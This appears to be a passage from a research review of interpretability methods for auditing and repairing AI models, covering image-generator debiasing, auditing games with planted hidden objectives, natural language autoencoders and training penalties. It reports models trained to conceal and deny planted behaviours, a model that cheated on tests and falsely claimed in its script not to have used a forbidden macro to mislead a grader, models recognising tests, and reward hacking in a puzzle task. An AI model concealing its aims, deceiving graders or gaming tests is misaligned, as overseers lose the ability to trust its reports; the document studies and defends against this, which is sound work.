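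Chen and colleagues also found a sign of feedback in Stable Diffusion 3. When a prompt named only an occupation, its text activations soon moved towards those of a prompt that also named the stereotypical gender or race. They think the image being generated influences the text activations, which then strengthen the stereotype in the image. Reading units only in the text encoder would not reveal this effect.

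To reduce the bias, the researchers trained a steering direction for each selected layer and added it to the image activations in the early steps. Their fairness score is 1 when all groups are equally common and 0 when only one appears. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3 on 100 occupations not used to find the layers or directions. The quality score is for the gender test.

| Method | Fairness, gender | Fairness, race | Image quality |
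|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.749 |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.484 |
| Plain difference in activations | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.749 |
| Trained directions, random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.749 |
| Trained directions, selected layers | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.739 |

The method greatly reduced bias with little loss of quality. In FLUX.1-dev, fairness rose from 0.084 to 0.600 for gender and from 0.164 to 0.489 for race. The gender score may be closer to perfect than it looks, because the test used only six pictures per prompt. If Chen and colleagues scored each prompt separately, even a perfectly balanced generator would average only about 0.69.

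The evidence that the selected layers are special is weaker. Steering at random layers achieved about two thirds of the improvement, so many layers can influence the bias even if some do so more strongly. As the failure of the plain difference illustrates, a model may still rely on a concept when an intervention on it has no effect.

### Removing a spurious link from a text classifier

With text, a person can sometimes remove a spurious link by reading a short list of features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) call this method SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They tested it on a classifier that uses the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to decide whether a biography belongs to a professor or a nurse.

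All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender. On a balanced test set that included female professors and male nurses, it was right about the profession 61.9% of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender.

To repair it, the researchers followed these steps:

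1. They estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature in the language model contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and kept the 67 most important features.
2. They read the texts that activated each feature and looked at which words it made more likely.
3. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promote female-associated language in women's biographies, and set them to zero.
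4. In one version, they then trained the classifier further on the original, unbalanced data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Agreement with gender (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen by a person | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
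| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Ablation alone raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%. With retraining, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its labeled data included no female professors or male nurses. The features a person chose matched those selected with balanced labels on overall accuracy and did better on the worst group. The researchers gave up on choosing neurons by hand because they could interpret almost none of them.

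The ablation repaired a classifier. Marks and colleagues did not test whether the language model wrote less stereotyped text afterwards, so the result can't be counted as a repair of a generator. The result also comes from a single task on a model with 70 million parameters. The people judging the features knew that gender was the planted signal, which made female-associated language easy to recognise as a problem. An auditor who did not suspect gender bias might have accepted some of the same features as a normal part of describing a nurse.

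### Choosing the target distribution

An auditor can't determine the right proportions from concept units. Suppose 30% of the people in an occupation are women, and 30% of the people a generator draws in that occupation are women. The generator matches the workforce, but its fairness discrepancy from an equal split is 0.28. Shi and colleagues would try to correct this generator, while an auditor who compares it with the workforce would pass it.

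*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) also takes the US workforce as its reference. Such figures depend on how occupations are defined. *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses 46% women for "cleaner", an average of two official categories. About 29% of janitors and building cleaners are women, compared with about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. A generator that draws 60% of cleaners as women would draw too many or too few, depending on which kind of cleaner the user meant. The workforce of one country is also an odd standard for users elsewhere.

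Researchers also choose which groups to include. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), which presents another method for reducing bias in FLUX.1-dev, considers only two genders because detectors and datasets for non-binary people were not available.

An equal split can't be a general rule either, because some prompts have a factual answer. Chen and colleagues mention that Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after a backlash over historically inaccurate depictions. They suggest balancing the output when a prompt leaves the matter open and following the prompt when it describes specific people or facts.

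The best reply to the objection is that developers who leave a model unchanged are also choosing a distribution, the one it learned from web pictures and their captions. Steering at least makes the choice explicit. In DiffLens, somebody has to set the probability of picking each class, and in FairFlow the ratio depends on how often the developer applies each direction. An auditor can compare the output with several references, such as the training data, the workforce and an equal split, and let the people responsible for the product decide which one should apply.

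### Side effects on other attributes

Suppressing one attribute can distort others when they share features. The side-pose feature in DiffLens is tied to both gender and age, so scaling it to produce more men could also produce older men. In tests by Shi and colleagues, H-Distribution sometimes changed a person's race while correcting gender.

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this kind of damage in image search and classification with CLIP, which is not a generative model. They wanted to remove gender from CLIP's image representations but keep hair colour. The usual method, choosing features with a probe and ablating them, raised the imbalance in search results from 0.114 to 0.260, although this figure varied widely.

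A better way of choosing the features lowered the imbalance to 0.061, but recognition of hair colour in the worst group fell from 0.755 to 0.528, where guessing gives 0.5. Removing a single direction built from several features, with an adjustment to protect hair colour, gave an imbalance of 0.079 and kept recognition in the worst group at 0.752. Careful editing can therefore avoid much of the damage, but it corrects less of the imbalance. Bărbălau and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address the known problem that reducing one bias can amplify another.

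Shi and colleagues reply to this concern with sample pictures in which smiles, glasses and backgrounds stay the same when the gender changes. They also report an average similarity of 0.95 between P2's original and edited pictures, where 1 means identical, but a single score can't show which attributes changed. Counting age, race and glasses before and after the gender correction, in the same kind of table used for the original link, would be more convincing.

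Correcting two attributes at once needs to be tested separately from correcting each one alone. When Chen and colleagues steered gender and race together in Stable Diffusion 3, image quality fell to 0.670, compared with about 0.74 for either attribute alone. Stronger steering reduced image quality to 0.551 and lowered the combined fairness score from 0.494 to 0.336.

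## Auditing language models for hidden or unwanted behaviour

Faults in a language model are harder to spot than a shortage of women in generated pictures of doctors, because they may appear only with certain topics or users, and the model can also learn during training to deny them. To learn which methods find such faults, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and challenge people or programs that don't know about it to find it.

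### A model with a concealed aim

Much of the later work builds on a game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Its concealed aim is to please the reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning, even where the scores are wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the model acquired this aim:

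1. Its pretraining text included invented documents about a study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.
2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

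In one 2025 auditing game, auditors had to find the single aim behind all of a model's odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded. In another 2025 game that it cites, auditors who could only prompt the models and read their replies failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

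A human team can play each game only once, because it then knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the human teams with agents, which are language models that use tools and choose their own next steps.

These agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own training data, but they failed when the autoencoder's training text lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first autoencoder was mainly a complicated way to search for the incriminating text.

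Their experiments support this suspicion. They trained an autoencoder on general text only, and it did not reliably help agents win, whether or not the agents had access to the target's training data. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of errors in reward models. Ordinary text search worked much better. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the fine-tuning data did worse because they expected to find the cause there and spent most of their searches on it.

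In this game, SAE features seem to have added little to a search of the training data. But many outside auditors can't search that data, so they need tools that work without it.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing on a single model can't show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular situations, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

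The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown it. During the audit, every target is told that it is PRISM-4.

Many of the models admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They collected conversations in which a model playing PRISM-4 admitted its behaviour under persistent questioning, then had another model rewrite the answers to remove the admission. The milder method trains the target model on the rewritten answers. The stronger one, KTO, also uses the original admissions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of concealing them gives 56 models.

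The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in most tests it gets one extra tool:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the target's reply.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of a reply.
- Text completion makes the target continue a piece of raw text, with no chat format.
- Petri is a program that runs conversations based on 106 preset scenarios. The agent can read summaries of the 50 most suspicious ones.
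- The SAE tool lists features that were active on 50 fixed prompts.
- The logit lens shows which words the activations partway through the target would predict.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- Steering uses either a direction for honesty or one that usually accompanies admissions.

The first three also have a batch version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and returns all the results at once.

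After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent named ten possible hidden behaviours. It succeeded if another language model judged one of them correct. The agent made 16 attempts for each combination of target and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all targets (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri summaries | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |
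| Batch prefilling | 51.6 |
| Batch user sampling | 53.2 |
| Batch text completion | 58.0 |

The three best tools only send inputs and read outputs. Tools that use activations did worse, and how much they helped depended on how the target model had been made. The next table compares the average of the five activation-based tools with chat alone.

| Behaviour taught with | Training against admissions | Difference from chat alone (percentage points) |
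|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Milder | Within 1 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

The models in the last row were hard for every method. Nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

SAE features helped little with any of the four types of target, although they were useful for some behaviours. For example, one document-trained model is sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features, which pointed it towards regulation and AI governance. But it did so in 14 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 each with batch prefilling and batch text completion.

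The test may underrate sparse autoencoders. The agent couldn't choose the prompts, and the 50 fixed ones are unlikely to activate the relevant features if the target misbehaves only when it writes code or talks to someone from Anthropic. The autoencoder was also trained on the ordinary Llama model, so it may have no feature for something the target learned later.

### Why agents miss good evidence

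A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Often the agent doesn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. With prefilling, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. The batch versions of these tools help because they try many different inputs without relying on the agent's judgement.

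Some tools distract the agent. Petri's summaries helped it identify the model that defers to users, raising its successes from 17 to 41 in 64 attempts. But its successes with the model that cares strongly about animal welfare fell from 60 to 37, partly because agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often. Honesty steering often made targets report faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted effort investigating.

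Even relevant evidence may not suggest the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the test cases. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is easy to recognise as a clue if you already know about the cheating. The agent did not know, and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Developers who judge a tool by whether its output fits a known fault will therefore overestimate how much it helps in a real audit.

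Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. For now, a developer should test a tool together with the person or agent who will use it.

AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. Every target has a hidden behaviour, and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A real auditor has to decide whether there is a fault. Anthropic included this decision in a blind test of a lighter version of its pre-deployment audit. The test group contained three models trained to sabotage work and two harmless ones, and a human auditor and an automated agent had to identify the saboteurs.

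### Comparing a new model with a panel

An auditor who finds a feature in a language model, such as one for public order, can't tell whether the feature is unusual by examining that model alone. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose comparing the model with a panel of others.

The atlas is a single sparse autoencoder trained on four models at once. Its encoder takes all four models' activations for the same text and produces one list of features, *z*. A separate decoder for each model turns *z* back into that model's activations. Because the models share these features, each feature needs to be named only once.

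To audit a new model with activations *h*, the auditor keeps the atlas fixed and fits one new decoder, *D*, so that *Dz* is as close to *h* as possible. The remainder,

*r* = *h* − *Dz*,

is whatever the panel's features can't reproduce. A second autoencoder trained only on *r* then lists features that may set the new model apart.

Wu and Che tested this on versions of Mistral and Qwen, two open 7-billion-parameter models. They planted three aims in each: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The feature for the planted aim ranked first among the remainder features in all six reported runs, which covered both models and three random seeds. Intervening on the remainder stopped the planted behaviour in every case and did not affect harmless control models. On Mistral, neither an ordinary autoencoder nor one trained on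 a pair of models ranked the planted aim first.

The ordinary Qwen model served as a test case with no planted fault. Its remainder contained a group of features for political arguments, including emergency powers, suspending media during unrest and putting law and order before individual rights. Steering along these features changed how often Qwen refused political requests and used law-and-order arguments. Its answers to 100 unrelated prompts did not change, which is good evidence that the features affect political answers specifically.

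The size of the remainder is harder to interpret. The atlas failed to reproduce 73% of the variation in Qwen's activations, compared with 31% to 41% for the four panel models. But Qwen was difficult to reproduce even in the other atlas, where it belonged to the panel and the figure was 53%. Leaving Mistral out of the panel raised its figure by about the same amount, from 35% to 59%. However, replacing Qwen's activations with the atlas's version harmed its text predictions much more than the same replacement harmed Mistral's.

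A difference from the panel also isn't necessarily a fault. Wu and Che say that their finding about Qwen holds only relative to these four models and the prompts they used. Conversely, if every model on the panel flatters users, flattery will probably be an ordinary feature of the atlas and won't show up in the remainder.

### Turning activations into text

All these methods leave somebody to interpret a list of features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a short description of an activation instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under audit. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate estimates, and the usual score is

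1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²),

where *m* is the mean activation. If always answering *m* gives an average error of 10 and the NLA's error is 4, the score is 0.6. The NLAs they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser's output close to the style of those summaries.

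In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a model's activations in text, to audit a model that tries to please its reward model. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents that had other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the NLA's descriptions of the target's activations, some of which referred to the behaviour as an example of known reward model biases.

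This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual preferences but never mentioned reward models.

The hint may also have come from the verbaliser's own weights rather than from the activation. The verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so the invented study was already in its weights. It might mention the study because it associates the study with chocolate in recipes, even if the activation doesn't contain that link. Such a hint would still help the auditor find the aim, but it would be weaker evidence of what the target was computing at that moment.

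### Whether the descriptions are true

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in which statements about the theme of the text were correct 64% of the time and statements about details 24% of the time.

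The post also describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in which one NLA started from normal summaries and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, their reconstruction scores were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims and 0.7% of the second's fitted the text. A good reconstruction score is therefore little evidence that a description is true.

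One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, and the last word is the part of the description that matters most for reconstruction. Training did remove useless additions. When every initial summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. The experiment used a small model and few documents, and even the normal NLA was far less accurate than Anthropic's, so the figures may not apply to larger models.

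*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the objective. Suppose a description links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to recover the activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be missing or wrong without affecting the score. Checking that claim requires changing the activation and observing what the model does.

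Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that auditors most need this advice when they suspect an ordinary model of hiding its true aim, but that it fails in that case because nobody knows what the aim is.

Their argument about the objective is convincing, and the Qwen experiment supports it. But the reply goes too far, because a hypothesis about a hidden aim can predict how the model will behave in a new situation or what its training data contains, and an auditor can check both predictions without already knowing the aim.

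### Audits of released models

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the switch. A hypothesis based on the descriptions led Anthropic to the training data.

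The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples in the data. This makes the cause plausible, but they don't report comparing the model with one retrained on corrected data, so it isn't clear that fixing the examples would stop the language switching.

In another case, automated behavioural tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. The researchers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool.

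To check this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates from gradients how much each feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the feature for the tool's 92 did. The graph confirmed the explanation, but the researchers don't report changing the model as a result.

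Mythos Preview used a macro in a training task that forbade them, and added a line to its script claiming that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was trying to mislead the grader, which its written reasoning did not mention. Anyone who read the script could see the false line, so the NLA mainly added a possible motive.

NLAs also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognises tests without saying so. Anthropic found signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in 16% of a test for destructive actions, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Šekrst and Geld point out that these signs might reflect artificial wording or a familiar test format rather than a belief about being tested.

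The model's activations seem to encode a difference between tests and ordinary use. To learn whether the model relies on that difference, an auditor has to change how the activations encode it and check whether the model then behaves worse. If it does, its good results in the original tests can't be trusted.

### Planted and natural faults

The main objection to auditing games is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this and cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, readable part of a model's activations. Their document-trained models have an additional weakness because they learned from texts that describe their own behaviour, and natural faults rarely come with such texts. Text completion prompts these models to continue the texts, which probably explains why agents with the batch version succeeded in 86.6% of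 their attempts on document-trained models with the milder concealment.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Every AuditBench model was trained to deny its behaviour, whereas many natural faults, such as the unexpected Russian answers, are visible in ordinary output.

Success also depends heavily on how the fault is planted. With the same 14 behaviours, average success across all tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of target to 22.2% on the hardest. Auditors can use these rates to compare tools, preferably on several types of target, but not to estimate how likely a tool is to find a fault that arose naturally.

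Some AuditBench models also had a fault that nobody had planted. After finishing their reply, they wrote an invented answer from the user. The researchers found, traced and fixed this fault without using any internal features. A language model that scanned the audit conversations for unexpected behaviour found it in 20.3% of them, almost always in models trained with KTO. The cause was an error in the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the affected models, the rate in the worst one fell from 66.3% of test replies to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

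## Repairing a model by retraining it with concept information

The AuditBench models that wrote their users' messages were easy to repair because the researchers could find the faulty examples and correct them. Often there is no faulty example to find. A skew may run through a whole dataset, or a behaviour may come from thousands of examples that each look harmless. A developer who knows which concept is involved can still use it to guide the retraining, in one of four ways:

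- Change the data so that the unwanted concept no longer goes together with the right answer.
- Remove the concept's direction from the activations during training, or keep training from strengthening it.
- Penalise the model when its output depends on the concept.
- Reward or penalise outputs according to how strongly they activate a concept unit.

All four change what the model learns, whereas ablating artifact channels only switches off part of a finished generator.

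### Turning feedback on concepts into new training data

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, developed a method called CBDebug for image classifiers with a concept bottleneck. A person looks through the model's concepts and marks those that should not matter, such as "forest" in a model that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Deleting the marked concepts is often not enough. The remaining ones may carry some of the same information, and the model may never have learned the useful ones properly. CBDebug therefore retrains the model in three steps:

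1. It runs every training picture through the bottleneck and records how active the marked concepts are.
2. It gives each picture a weight, so that the marked concepts no longer predict the class.
3. It pastes or blends images of the marked concepts into some of the low-weight pictures, which makes those concepts less informative still.

To find the weights, CBDebug makes a second copy of the records from step 1 and shuffles the class labels, which breaks any link between background and bird. A small classifier then learns to tell original records from shuffled ones. If it gives a record the probability *η* of being shuffled, the picture's weight is

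*u* = *η* / (1 − *η*).

Suppose the training set has 100 waterbirds, 90 of them on water and 10 on land, and 100 landbirds with the proportions reversed. After shuffling, each of the four combinations has about 50 records. Waterbirds on land appear 10 times in the original and 50 times in the shuffled copy, so *η* is 50/60 and each such record gets a weight of 5. Each waterbird on water gets a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56. Each combination now has a weighted total of 50, so the background no longer helps to identify the bird.

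Six people marked concepts in two kinds of model, and Enouen and Galhotra retrained each model according to each person's choices. The Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score concepts described in words, while PIP-Net learns concepts as typical patches from the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, another image set with a known spurious correlation.

| Method | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
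|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 | 84.5 | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Concepts removed | 13.9 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| Reweighting only | 55.6 | 87.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

The largest gain is 26.1 percentage points, and the other three are between 4.8 and 7.5. The largest is also the least certain, with a standard deviation of about 16 points across the six sessions, and reweighting alone did slightly better in that case. On a two-class task, the repaired model was still right only about half the time for its worst group.

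The concepts the models used after retraining are better evidence that the method works as intended. After ordinary retraining, the Post-hoc CBM used new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo", in place of the deleted ones. After CBDebug, its five most important concepts for each class all described birds.

A language model can also do the marking. On CelebA, this raised the classifier's worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered its average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

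Enouen and Galhotra tested only classifiers. The weights should also work for a generator, with "doctor" in place of the bird and gender in place of the background, but someone would have to test whether the generated doctors become more balanced by gender.

### Blocking a direction during training

Another approach is to block the direction behind a shortcut during training, so that the model has to fit the data some other way. The developer hopes the alternative generalises better. Casademunt and colleagues did this in 2025 with concept ablation fine-tuning, which Fel and colleagues class among methods that apply the same rule to every example.

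*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a similar experiment with its set of persona directions. While fine-tuning a model on data that normally causes emergent misalignment, the researchers subtracted the part of the activations along these directions whenever the model processed text. None of the resulting model's replies showed broad misalignment, and its average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 for the model fine-tuned without the subtraction.

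The persona directions overlap with a direction for acting as an assistant, so the subtraction might simply have disrupted the assistant's usual behaviour. To rule this out, the researchers first removed the overlap from the persona directions, and the result held. Subtracting the directions from the weight updates instead of from the activations had no effect.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a softer constraint. It identifies a small set of features that control the misaligned behaviour and adds a training penalty for strengthening them. Across six fine-tuning domains, this cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% without hurting performance on the intended task. But the misalignment returned when fine-tuning continued long enough, apparently through other features or layers, and changes to the method only partly restored the protection. Developers who use this method therefore need to keep testing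 the model's behaviour, because misalignment may return even if the blocked features do not strengthen.

### Penalising reliance on a concept

Blocking a direction means treating any use of it as a fault. This can be too strict, since a model must recognise harm to refuse harmful requests. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish rules that limit reliance from rules that limit expression. Under a reliance rule, for example, a program that screens job applications may encode the applicant's gender but must not base its score on it. An expression rule limits what the output or the activations may contain, such as harmful instructions. A model that refuses a harmful request relies on the concept "harmful" without expressing it in the answer.

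Their employer has a stake in the results. In Goodfire's *intentional design*, interpretability is the technology the company exists to advance and apply.

To enforce a rule about reliance, Fel and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

*L* = *L*(task) + *λ* × average of *a*²,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty and *a* estimates how much the concept contributes to the output. They tried several estimates. The one that worked best on language models is

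*a* = (∇*s*(*h*)·*v*)(*h*·*v*).

Here *v* is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and *s* is the score that should not depend on the concept. The first factor is how fast *s* changes when the activations *h* move along *v*, and the second is how much of the concept *h* contains.

In a made-up example, a model scores a reply by *s* = 2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂, where *h*₂ represents flattery, so *v* is (0, 1). For a reply with *h* = (1, 0.5), *a* is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the penalty is 2.25. If training reduces the weight 3 to zero, the penalty disappears, but *h*₂ is still 0.5 and a probe can still read the flattery. The penalty also disappears if the weight stays at 3 and the earlier layers stop representing flattery, so that *h*₂ is zero. Because the formula gives both outcomes the same penalty, a developer who wants the concept to stay readable can keep the penalty from changing *h*₂.

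When the background in the training photographs perfectly predicted the kind of bird, such penalties raised the worst-group accuracy of image classifiers with unfrozen weights from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. On chest X-rays, a language model chose the suspicious features from a sparse autoencoder, and penalising reliance on them worked at least as well as training on balanced data.

### Sycophancy that no example shows

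The main test on language models used OLMo 3, an open model that becomes more sycophantic during preference training. To measure its sycophancy, Fel and colleagues asked it factual multiple-choice questions, told it that its answers were wrong, and counted how often it changed them.

Filtering the training data for sycophancy would remove almost nothing. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the replies to be sycophantic, and more of these were among the rejected replies than among the preferred ones. OLMo 3's sycophancy likely comes from how the pairs were produced. Most of the preferred replies came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected ones from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one. OLMo 3 may have picked up this sycophancy by learning to prefer the large model's replies, even though hardly any of them are individually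 sycophantic.

Fel and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy from the model before preference training. They then penalised reliance on this direction in the preference margin, which is how much more strongly the model favours the preferred reply than the rejected one. Training with the formula above kept sycophancy close to its earlier level, while benchmark scores rose almost as much as in ordinary preference training.

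Preventative steering with the same direction gave moderate results. Three other methods did no better than training with a lower learning rate, which reduces the sycophancy but also the benefits:

- filtering out up to 30,000 pairs that activated the direction;
- lowering the reward for replies that activated it;
- inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model doesn't adopt it as a habit.

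The penalty also worked on OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 32 billion. The best values of *λ* were similar at all three sizes, so a developer would need only a short search.

This is an impressive result for a fault that filtering could not fix, but it depends on how *a* is estimated. Other estimates, which compare the score before and after changing the concept at random, failed on the same task. Fel and colleagues suspect that these estimates need some visible trace of the behaviour in the data, but they don't test this explanation directly. The measure of sycophancy is also crude, because a model that abandons a wrong answer when challenged also counts as sycophantic. A model that almost never changed its answers would therefore score very well.

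### Rewarding outputs according to a feature

In reinforcement learning, a concept unit can take over part of the grader's job. This is attractive when grading is expensive. To check a long answer for invented facts, for example, somebody or something has to look up every claim. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, also at Goodfire, trained probes to replace most of that work for Gemma-3-12B-IT, a small open chat model:

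1. Gemma answered questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, labelled each factual claim in the answers as supported or invented.
2. One probe learned to find the claims in Gemma's activations, and another learned to estimate whether a claim was invented.
3. Whenever the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it, and write a suitable response.
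4. Two further probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so training could raise the reward only by changing the text. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

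The whole system reduced invented claims by 58%, but retraining accounts for only part of this. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model inventing fewer claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which led to fewer invented claims in the rest of the answer. The last 13 came from corrections that fixed a claim. The system also generated 32 versions of every correction and kept the best.

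Someone who downloaded the trained weights but didn't use the probes would therefore get a reduction of about 10%. The probes also helped the original Gemma. Inserting corrections into its answers gave a reduction of 31%, about the same as the trained model achieved without inserted corrections.

Prasad and colleagues checked several possible side effects. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not avoid invented claims just by making fewer claims. Across ten standard benchmarks, its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and the other scores changed by at most one point. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers and chose the trained model's in 50.9% of them. In rare cases, the text broke down after repeated or severe corrections, which was the worst side effect.

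Gemini provided the labels for the probes and also graded the final answers, so any consistent mistake it makes would go unnoticed both times. The researchers reduced this risk by auditing the labels by hand. The probes also caught only 56% of the invented claims, and the model fixed or properly retracted 58% of the claims they caught.

### Penalising a cheat

A feature can lower the reward as well as supply it. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model, on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range containing the target. The exact target is in a file that the model is told not to open, and opening the file makes the puzzle easy.

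They subtracted an expression score from the reward:

*r*′ = *r* − *λs*.

The score *s* is the strongest activation along a "cheating" direction during an attempt, expressed in standard deviations above or below the average of 32 attempts at the same puzzle. The value of *λ* was at most 0.4. At 0.4, an attempt that opens the file and succeeds at once, with *r* = 1 and *s* = 1, receives 0.6. An honest attempt that needs two tries, with *r* = 0.9 and *s* = −1, receives 1.3.

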